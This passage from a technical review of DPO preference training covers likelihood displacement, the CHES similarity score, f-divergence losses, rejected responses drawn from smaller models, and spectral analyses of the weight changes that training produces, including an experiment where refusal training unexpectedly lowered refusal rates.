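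The score is an approximation. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, each inner product between two hidden states has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. They found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice, and they set them all to 1 in the score.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on each subset. On UltraFeedback, displacement increased with every step up in CHES score. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. Neither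 did the inner product of the two final hidden states.

Part of this success may come from length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same vector v, CHES equals |y_w|(|y_l| − |y_w|)‖v‖², whose sign depends only on which response is longer. High-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected responses. Testing the length difference as a rival predictor would show how much the hidden states add.

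Razin and colleagues therefore use a second version when they filter data. It replaces both sums with averages over tokens, so two responses with identical hidden states score zero whatever their lengths.

### Training towards refusal

Their safety experiment reproduced the "No over Never" problem with whole responses. They started with Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the training part of SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals became the chosen responses. If both answers had the same label, the reward model PairRM picked the better one.

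For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO then trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and refusal rates on the training prompts collapsed:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The drops on held-out prompts were similar. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot easily explain them, because the training had no helpfulness objective. Some prompts that had originally produced two refusals produced harmful answers after training.

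Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a chosen-likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Training on "gold" responses, which came from a more diverse set of models and had human labels, also avoided displacement. Filtering still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

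The comparison is stronger evidence for choosing distinct pairs than for using CHES to find them. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. The judge's labels already showed which pairs were mixed, so a developer could have kept those without calculating hidden states. CHES would be more useful for tasks without such labels, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by it improves general instruction following. Training on a random subset of the same size would also help to separate the effect of which pairs are chosen from the effect of using fewer pairs.

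The later OGPSA safety-training experiments fit the explanation, because ordinary DPO on pairs of refusals and unsafe answers increased resistance to jailbreaks. Razin and colleagues do not claim that harmful displacement is common, and they note that DPO has improved many models in general use.

### Which kind of similarity matters

The argument for using distinct pairs assumes that similar responses cause displacement. If similarity simply means shared wording, this assumption conflicts with the finding that edit distance fails to predict displacement. However, Yuan and colleagues found that shared tokens raise the inner product of the two gradients.

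Both findings can be true. Displacement depends on the difference between ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ and ‖s_w‖², and shared wording affects both quantities. When two responses are nearly identical, s_w and s_l are nearly equal, so the DPO step is short. CHES likewise approaches zero as H_l approaches H_w. The highest CHES scores require H_l to point in the same direction as H_w and be longer, and edit distance does not measure which vector is longer.

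A low edit distance also doesn't imply a similar meaning. "The shop opens at 3" and "The shop opens at 2" differ in one token but contradict each other. Two refusals can mean the same thing and share almost no words. Of these two pairs, only the refusals have the structure that caused trouble in the refusal experiment.

### One pair and many pairs

Kim and colleagues put the main cause elsewhere, in the interaction between pairs. For 64 prompts, they collected four kinds of response:

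- a chosen response written by GPT-4o
- a contrasting rejected response, also from GPT-4o
- an independent response with a different style and meaning
- a correlated response, which they made by editing the chosen one with synonyms and paraphrases

In the single-sample mode, Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on one pair, recorded the changes, and restored the original parameters before trying the next pair. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the independent one hardly changed. The correlated response also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. In the batch mode, they took one step along the sum of all the pairs' gradients, and many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to *semantic spillover*, in which the gradient of one pair affects similar responses in others.

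The paper's theorem rules out this effect. It predicts that a response gains probability if it wins more often in the data than the current model implies, and that a response absent from the data keeps the same probability. A chosen response that appears once has won every comparison, so its probability should always rise. These predictions hold if each response has its own parameters, as in a lookup table, but a language model shares its parameters across responses. Even in the single-sample mode, the correlated response gains probability, which departs from the theorem.

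The batch result is also less conclusive than it looks, because the batch step adds the gradients without averaging them and so can be up to 64 times as long as a single-pair step. Some chosen responses might have fallen after a step of that length on their own pair. Single-pair steps of the same length would separate spillover from the effect of a longer step.

Displacement does not need many pairs, since Razin and colleagues observed it when training on one prompt at a time. Kim and colleagues found that a single pair does not always produce it, at least when the two responses contrast clearly and training stops after one step. Razin and colleagues also prove that other pairs make displacement worse when one prompt's chosen response is another's rejected response, and that this can happen even when the preferences are distinct.

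### An explanation based on the loss

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (February 2026) traces displacement to the loss. It replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a general *f-divergence*,

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) f(t_y), where t_y = π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

The KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t log t. Repeating the derivation of DPO with another suitable f gives the loss

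L = −log σ(β[f′(t_w) − f′(t_l)])

where t_w and t_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses.

The same loss also follows from a weaker objective that penalises drift only on responses in the dataset. A prompt usually has only two such responses, so some other response probably has at least as high a reward as either. Under the weaker objective, the policy can move probability to that other response without a penalty. An optimal policy therefore never leaves t for a dataset response above the value that minimises f. For f(t) = t log t this value is 1/e, so the probability of every dataset response, chosen or rejected, falls to at most 37% of its reference value.

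The paper calls f *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at t = 1 or higher. This condition removes the forced fall, but the paper proves only that it is necessary and leaves open whether it is sufficient. The argument also covers only optimal policies, not how training reaches them. Because DPO's loss also follows from the ordinary objective, the result shows that the loss is compatible with displacement, not that it causes displacement.

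The proposed method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, whose minimum is at t = 1. Its derivative, (log t)/t, peaks at t = e. The loss therefore pushes a chosen response's probability up to at most 2.7 times its reference value, and pushes it back down beyond that. The penalty on the rejected response also ends early. For example, if β = 0.01, the chosen response is at its reference probability, and the rejected one has lost 6 units of log-probability, the factor on the rejected gradient is about 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.005 under DPO.

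The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and TL;DR summaries. Chosen responses became less likely under both DPO and SquaredPO, but the drop was smaller under SquaredPO. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch kept becoming less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the starting model.

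| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it never moved clearly above 50%, so it did little to improve the summaries. A loss that stops pushing so early should preserve the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2, the two methods were about equal after one epoch (29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO, with length correction).

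Both the loss and the content of the pairs affect how the probability of chosen responses changes during training. Under the same DPO loss, this probability rose on low-CHES pairs and fell on high-CHES ones. On the same TL;DR pairs, a different loss made it fall less. But the loss-based account does not predict which responses gain the lost probability, and cannot explain why training on a preference for "No" over "Never" should make "Yes" more likely.

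### Rejected responses from smaller models

Even if distinct pairs are better, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (October 2026) suggests that rejected responses can differ too much from the chosen ones. It studies *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's answers. A common recipe uses the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's own answer as the rejected one.

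In the paper's log-linear model, training on a pair moves the policy along the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features, so features they share cancel. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a programming task is max(xs), the largest number in a list. If the rejected answer is min(xs), the two differ on the main point, which is which number to select. If the rejected answer is max(0, max(xs)), it already selects the maximum and differs only in wrongly returning 0 when every number is negative.

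To put numbers on this, let the three features be "selects the maximum", "selects the minimum" and "has a floor at zero". The correct program is (1, 0, 0), and the two wrong ones are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Training against each wrong program changes the scores as follows, per unit of step size:

| Program | Rejected: min(xs) | Rejected: max(0, max(xs)) |
|---|---|---|
| max(xs) | +1 | 0 |
| min(xs) | −1 | 0 |
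| max(0, max(xs)) | +1 | −1 |

The first pair promotes selecting the maximum, but it also promotes the near miss. The second pair only discourages the floor at zero. Which pair is better depends on what the student still gets wrong. A student that confuses maximum and minimum needs the first pair, while one that already selects the maximum needs the second.

The paper scores a source of rejected responses by how far it shifts the initial update, relative to a baseline source, in the direction that most improves task performance. If the average size of this shift is a and a share c of it points the wrong way, the net benefit is a(1 − 2c). For a = 2 and c = 0.25, the net benefit is 1. The paper proves that a source with a positive net benefit beats the baseline if the total training step is small enough. Developers cannot observe a or c directly, so they can use this result to come up with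 experiments, but they cannot rank real sources with it alone.

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's verified solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then trained with DPO on 24,248 others. Within each student size, only the rejected responses varied, and all failed at least one automatic test. The score is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests for new problems.

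In all 18 combinations of student and smaller source model, training on the smaller model's failures produced a better student than training on the student's own failures. The 14B student's score rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected responses from a 1B Llama model rose from 0% to 100%. The other rejected responses came from the original model of the student's size. Rejected responses from Qwen2.5 3B improved the same student by 3.1 points on programming and 1.9 on mathematics.

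Further controls tested which part of the rejected text mattered:

- *Gibberish.* Meaningless text of the same length did about as well as further imitation of the chosen responses alone, except on the 7B student, where it helped more.
- *Real programs for the wrong problems.* These beat gibberish at every student size, by up to 1.28 points.
- *Shuffled programs.* Real programs for the wrong problems, with their tokens in random order, also beat gibberish at every size, by up to 0.73 points.

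Gibberish differs from the chosen response more than any real program does, so difference alone does not make a rejected response useful. The response must also have something in common with the task. The shuffled programs show that code vocabulary provides part of the benefit, even without a coherent mistake.

The paper also argues that rejected responses work better when the reference model finds them unlikely. For each problem, it sampled eight candidates from the same source and selected for low or high likelihood, while matching the fraction of tests passed and keeping lengths within 32 tokens. With a 1.5B source, low-likelihood selection scored 63.1% and high-likelihood selection scored 61.9%. This is good evidence that likelihood matters within one source, but it does not isolate the effect of direction. Unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients, so the selection probably changed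 the size of the updates as well as their content.

In the paper, neither the likelihood curves nor the reward margins matched the ranking of the sources, so these gains are not evidence that smaller models' responses work by preventing displacement.

### What new pairs can correct, and what they cost

Side weights can stop a chosen response from becoming less likely, but they do not control which alternative replaces it, as the "No over Never" example shows. In the table, the token vectors are again fixed, and changes in log-probability are in units of C.

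| Training | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No over Never, DPO | −0.4 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| No over Never, side weights of 3:1 | +0.12 | −1.08 | +0.12 |
| No over Yes, DPO | +1.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |

Side weights of 3:1 fall within this pair's disentanglement band of about 2.5 to 4.6. The chosen token, "No", rises and the rejected token, "Never", falls, but "Yes" gains as much as "No". A higher ratio within the band would make "Yes" less likely, but a developer who looked only at the two trained tokens would have no reason to choose it. Using "Yes" instead of "Never" as the rejected token puts the intended contrast into the gradient. It also makes "Never" more likely, which is harmless if the aim is disagreement but not if it is moderation.

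For the same reason, a model could not have learned the difference between refusing and complying from a pair of two refusals, whatever the pair's weight. It would have had to learn that from the other pairs in the batch.

The drawbacks of obtaining better pairs depend on the method. CHES filtering needs little computation, but in the refusal experiment it worked only when Razin and colleagues discarded at least 85% of the data. Losing that much may be acceptable for a narrow goal like refusal, but in a general dataset it could remove whole topics or the subtle comparisons that developers had paid annotators to make.

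*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* estimates that generating new rejected responses with smaller models took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the compute needed with the original model, which was the same size as the student. But the experiments relied on automatic tests to confirm that every rejected answer was wrong, and such tests are rarely available for open-ended writing.

New chosen responses led to larger losses on benchmarks. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues generated 16 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best from these and the original chosen response. After two rounds, their 8B model beat an ordinary DPO model on 58.6% of validation prompts, as scored by the same reward model. It scored 68.6% on the instruction-following test IFEval, against 76.2% for ordinary DPO, and 77.0% on GSM8K, against 80.5%. Kim and colleagues see no consistent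 sign that the model exploited the reward model, but the lower scores suggest that the model also learned something from the new pairs other than how to give better answers.

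## What the finished weight change contains

The finished weight change is the trained parameters minus the starting ones, which equals the sum of all the training steps. Scaling and directional interventions act on individual steps, but they affect the finished model only through this sum. Its direction could mainly encode the preference, or it could mostly reflect what any fine-tuning does to a model.

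### Whether the steps add up

A hundred steps of length 1 add up to a change of length 100 if they all point in the same direction, but only 10 if they are all perpendicular to one another. The finished change therefore summarises training well only if the steps continue to point in similar directions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, compared DPO in this respect with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model writes new responses throughout training. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and collected the finished model's answers to questions from Anthropic-HH. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and computed

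G = ⟨∇L, ∇L′⟩

where L is the training loss and L′ is the average negative log-likelihood of the final answers. If G is positive, a small gradient step on L also makes the final answers more likely.

G stayed positive throughout under DPO, but was close to zero and slightly negative under PPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO has a stable target while PPO's keeps moving. However, G is an inner product, so it can be near zero because the gradients are short or because they are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine would distinguish the two cases.

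Wang and colleagues also split DPO's gradient into its chosen and rejected parts. At first, the chosen part moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected part moved it away. From about step 3,500 the rejected part also moved it towards them, and after about step 5,500 the chosen part moved it away. These reversals reflect changes in direction, because a change in norm cannot reverse the sign of an inner product. The norms of the two parts stayed of the same order. But removing the rejected part early in training, or the chosen part late, lowered performance or made training unstable, so a part of the gradient that moves the model away from its final answers can still be useful.

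Unusually long gradients were rare, but they typically gave a large negative G. This is some support for clipping, which shortens them.

### Singular value decomposition

Researchers usually study the change to each weight matrix separately. *Singular value decomposition* writes such a change, ΔW, as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The input directions v_i are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions u_i. The *singular values* σ_i are zero or positive, in decreasing order. For an input vector k, component i adds u_i to the output, multiplied by σ_i and by how far k extends along v_i. The squared singular values add up to the squared length of ΔW, so with singular values of 3 and 1, the first component accounts for 90% of the squared length. Reversing the change, from ΔW to −ΔW, leaves the singular values unchanged.

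### Taking a weight change apart

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, applied this decomposition to LoRA adapters with at most 64 components per matrix. They call the 16 strongest components the *head* and the others the *tail*. In a run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a few components became much stronger, but the rest did not disappear. The largest singular value grew from 0.0014 at step 31 to 0.0170 at step 837. The effective rank stayed between about 41 and 44. This measure estimates how many components matter, based on how evenly the singular values are spread. This pattern recurred in 12 settings, including Qwen and Llama models and both DPO and GRPO.

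To find out what the two parts do, Zhang and colleagues trained two adapters with DPO on synthetic tasks that a program can check. The training data favoured short computations for the "Direct" adapter and problems with several steps for the "Deliberate" adapter. They deleted the head or the tail from each finished adapter and loaded the remainder into the starting model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two wordings of each task. The trap tasks expose shortcuts and excessive deliberation.

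| Loaded into the starting model | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| Direct, complete | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 |
| Direct, head only | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Direct, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |
| Deliberate, complete | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Deliberate, head only | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Deliberate, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

The head alone changed the scores a lot, while the tail alone barely changed them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the head accounts for the visible effect of training, but this is only partly right, because the head alone often moved the scores the wrong way. On familiar tasks, the complete Direct adapter raised accuracy by 8 points, while its head alone lowered it by nearly 14. Across the six separate scores, the complete Direct adapter differs from its head by 20.5 points on average, but from the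 starting model by only 10.2. For the Deliberate adapter, the corresponding differences are 12.5 and 11.1 points.

The two parts evidently interact, since the tail has almost no effect alone but turns a damaged model into an improved one when added to it. Some of the damage may be to the format of the answers, because the scoring program reads only the text after a fixed marker.

Zhang and colleagues also exchanged parts between the runs. On average, the Deliberate head with the Direct tail scored within 3.2 points of the Deliberate head alone, but 10.8 points from the complete Deliberate adapter. The Direct head with the Deliberate tail was 3.4 points from the Direct head alone and 18.3 from the complete Direct adapter. Behaviour therefore followed the source of the head, as they conclude, but adding the other run's tail did not restore the complete adapter's scores, so each head seems to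 need its own tail. Reassembling an adapter from its own head and tail and scoring it again would rule out an error in the loading procedure.

In another experiment, they deleted either the head or the tail after every training step. On familiar tasks, head-only training reached 16.3% and 19.8% for the two runs, compared with 27.8% and 32.5% for ordinary training. Tail-only training matched the starting model's scores to four decimal places. This result is little evidence of what weak components can learn, because the procedure kept deleting the 16 largest components, and any component that started to grow would soon have been among them. The scores on unfamiliar tasks are also unstable. The ordinary Direct run scored 11.5% on them here and 5.3% in the earlier experiment.

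Finally, Zhang and colleagues replaced some prompts' response pairs with pairs from other prompts. When every prompt had the wrong pair, accuracy on familiar tasks fell to 9.5% and 3.1%, below the starting model's 13.9%. They did not decompose these weight changes, so the experiment does not show whether a strong head requires meaningful preferences.

### The same shape without a preference

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reported a more direct test. Altaf ran DPO on a supervised fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B for one epoch, using 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn.

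The *stable rank* of a weight change ΔW is its squared length divided by σ_1², given here as a fraction of its maximum. A low value means that a few components are much stronger than the rest. The *overlap* compares the 16 leading output directions of two weight changes. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and about 0.04 if one subspace is random.

| | DPO | DPO, second seed | Half-swapped DPO |
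|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs | 65% | 74% | 51% |
| Length of the weight change | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Stable rank | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Overlap with the first DPO run | – | 0.28 | 0.27 |

A random matrix has a stable rank of 0.436, so all three changes are far from noise. But the control's change is similarly concentrated to those of the real runs, even though the control learned no preference. Other fine-tuning also produces concentrated changes, with stable ranks between 0.093 and 0.097 after training on instructions, Wikipedia or code, and 0.042 after training on text with shuffled words.

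These results show that neither a strong head nor a leading subspace that recurs from run to run is evidence that a model has learned preferences. The length of the weight change cannot explain the learned preference either, since the control moved just as far. The equal lengths are partly expected, because AdamW largely removes differences in gradient size and all three runs took the same number of steps.

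It does not follow that the direction of the weight change is unrelated to the preference. Two changes of equal length from the same starting model can differ only in direction, so the difference in ranking accuracy must come from there. Stable rank and overlap can miss it in several ways:

- *Sign.* At the start of DPO, swapping the labels of every pair exactly reverses the gradient. The first plain gradient step would then have the same singular values and an overlap of 1 with the original step, but the opposite effect on the preference.
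- *Strength.* The overlap treats the 16 directions equally, so it does not register which of them are strong.
- *Small components.* Most of the squared length is in the long tail, outside the leading directions. Suppose that two changes are (10, 1) and (10, 0), and that only the second coordinate affects the ranking of responses. Their cosine is 0.995, yet only the first change teaches the preference.

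The overlap figures are also not directly comparable, because the second DPO run used a new sample of pairs while the control used the same pairs as the first run. The shared text may have raised the control's overlap and hidden an effect of the labels. A second DPO run on the original pairs would be a fairer comparison. Altaf also notes that the test covers one small model and a modest strength of preference, and the accuracies come from only about 190 pairs.

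The cosine between the complete weight changes would be more informative, because it keeps the signs and includes every component. Another test would be to subtract the half-swapped change from the real one and add the difference to the starting model. If ranking accuracy rose, the difference would contain at least part of the preference.

Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with Altaf's. A head can strongly affect behaviour even if its subspace is the usual one for fine-tuning, because the effect also depends on signs and strengths within that subspace.

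### DPO as a fixed shift of the hidden state

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes an even simpler description, in which DPO shifts the model's hidden states along a single vector. Developers can produce such a shift by adding a *steering vector* to the hidden state while the model runs, without training the model.

The argument is exact for responses of one token. As before, token z has the score ⟨h, W_z⟩, where h is the final hidden state. The softmax total is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

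log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) = ⟨h, W_w − W_l⟩

The gradient of this gap with respect to h is W_w − W_l, which does not depend on the prompt. If every preference pair had the same two tokens, DPO would push every hidden state in the same direction. A local linear approximation then gives

h_DPO(x) ≈ h_0(x) + αd

with a fixed vector d and a strength α.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out the gap in this argument. When the token pair varies, W_w − W_l varies too, and the equation no longer implies a common direction. Only the local approximation then supports a fixed d. For longer responses, the equation is exact only at the first position where the two responses differ, because their contexts differ after that.

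Yuan and colleagues' sentiment task shows how a fixed shift can fail. The useful direction is the vector for "positive" minus the vector for "negative" when the statement is positive, and the reverse when it is negative. With equal numbers of both, the average direction is zero, and any fixed shift that helps one group harms the other, so the model has to shift its hidden state according to the statement. A fixed shift is more plausible for a preference that favours the same behaviour on almost every prompt, such as a polite tone.

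If one component of ΔW dominated a matrix, the matrix's output for an input k would change by about σ_1⟨v_1, k⟩u_1. The direction u_1 is fixed, but the size and sign of the change depend on k, so the shift is constant only if ⟨v_1, k⟩ is about the same for all inputs. In Altaf's DPO run, the first component held only 5.8% of the squared length on average. The fixed-vector view could still hold, because inputs that lie mostly along v_1 would give that component a disproportionate effect.

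Jafari and colleagues trained adapters on the attention matrices with DPO and measured the average shift in hidden states for many concepts. They compared each shift with a steering vector for the same concept, calculated from contrasting examples. The agreement varied between concepts, and they acknowledge that low agreement does not exclude some other fixed direction. *Alignment may be localized* (2025) reports that the effect of preference tuning in one language model was concentrated in a few middle layers. That would narrow down where a shift occurs, but the shift could still be fixed or depend on the prompt.

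### Separating length from direction

When two training methods produce different results, their finished changes usually differ in both length and direction. A control experiment can separate the two:

1. Train both methods from the same starting model and save their weight changes, Δ_A and Δ_B.
2. Multiply Δ_A by several factors, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5, and test the starting model with each version added. Only the length varies.
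3. Rescale Δ_B to each of those lengths and repeat the tests. At each length, only the direction differs between the methods.
4. Add reference changes of the same lengths, such as a random one and one from DPO with half-swapped labels.

Suppose method A scores 60 with a weight change of length 2, and method B scores 64 with a weight change of length 1. If halving A's change raises its score to 64, length is enough to explain B's advantage. If A still scores 60, the advantage comes from direction.

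Altaf ran parts of this experiment on the released Qwen3-0.6B, whose post-training includes more than preference optimisation. The base model solved 59.5% of the GSM8K maths problems. Adding a random change of the same length as the real one in every matrix reduced this to 4.1% and 4.8% in two draws. Adding a change with the real singular values but random directions reduced it to 5.8%. Adding the real change produces the instruct model, which scored 64.5% in its own chat format.

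The formats differ, so Altaf also tested the base model plus the real change with the base model's prompt. It scored only 19.9%, but many answers hit the length limit. Of the answers that finished, 42% were correct, compared with 7–8% after the random changes. The length and singular values of a weight change therefore do not determine its effect. However, a random direction is a weak comparison, and two variants of DPO would differ far less.

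The rescaling test is closer to a choice developers face. Altaf multiplied the whole post-training change by about 0.75. A comparison edit reached the same length by halving only the weaker components. The stronger components held 41.4% of the squared length, so this edit rotated the change by roughly 19°. The table gives results on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with eight sampled answers to each.

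| Edit | Average accuracy | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Weaker components halved | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole change multiplied by 0.75 | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Shortening the weight change without altering its direction raised accuracy by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 4.5. The edit that shortened it to the same length but also altered its direction gained only 0.6 points. On this test, the original change was too long, but its direction was better than the edited one. The best length depends on the task. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a stronger uniform reduction lowered accuracy from 25.9% to 22.9%, though the interval for this difference includes zero.

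Numerical precision can spoil such comparisons. Many models store their weights in bf16, a format with only 8 significant bits, so changes smaller than half a rounding unit are lost. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. The DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by only 0.4% of their norm, and 39% of the stored values stayed identical. Because rounding removes some entries and keeps others, even uniformly scaling a small weight change can alter its direction. The edited weights should therefore stay in a more precise format during the tests.

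Altaf did not rescale the DPO weight changes or compare different preference losses at equal length. The real and half-swapped runs come closest to such a comparison because their weight changes already matched in length. In a full comparison, researchers should also match the KL divergence from the starting model, since two weight changes of equal length can alter the model's outputs by very different amounts.
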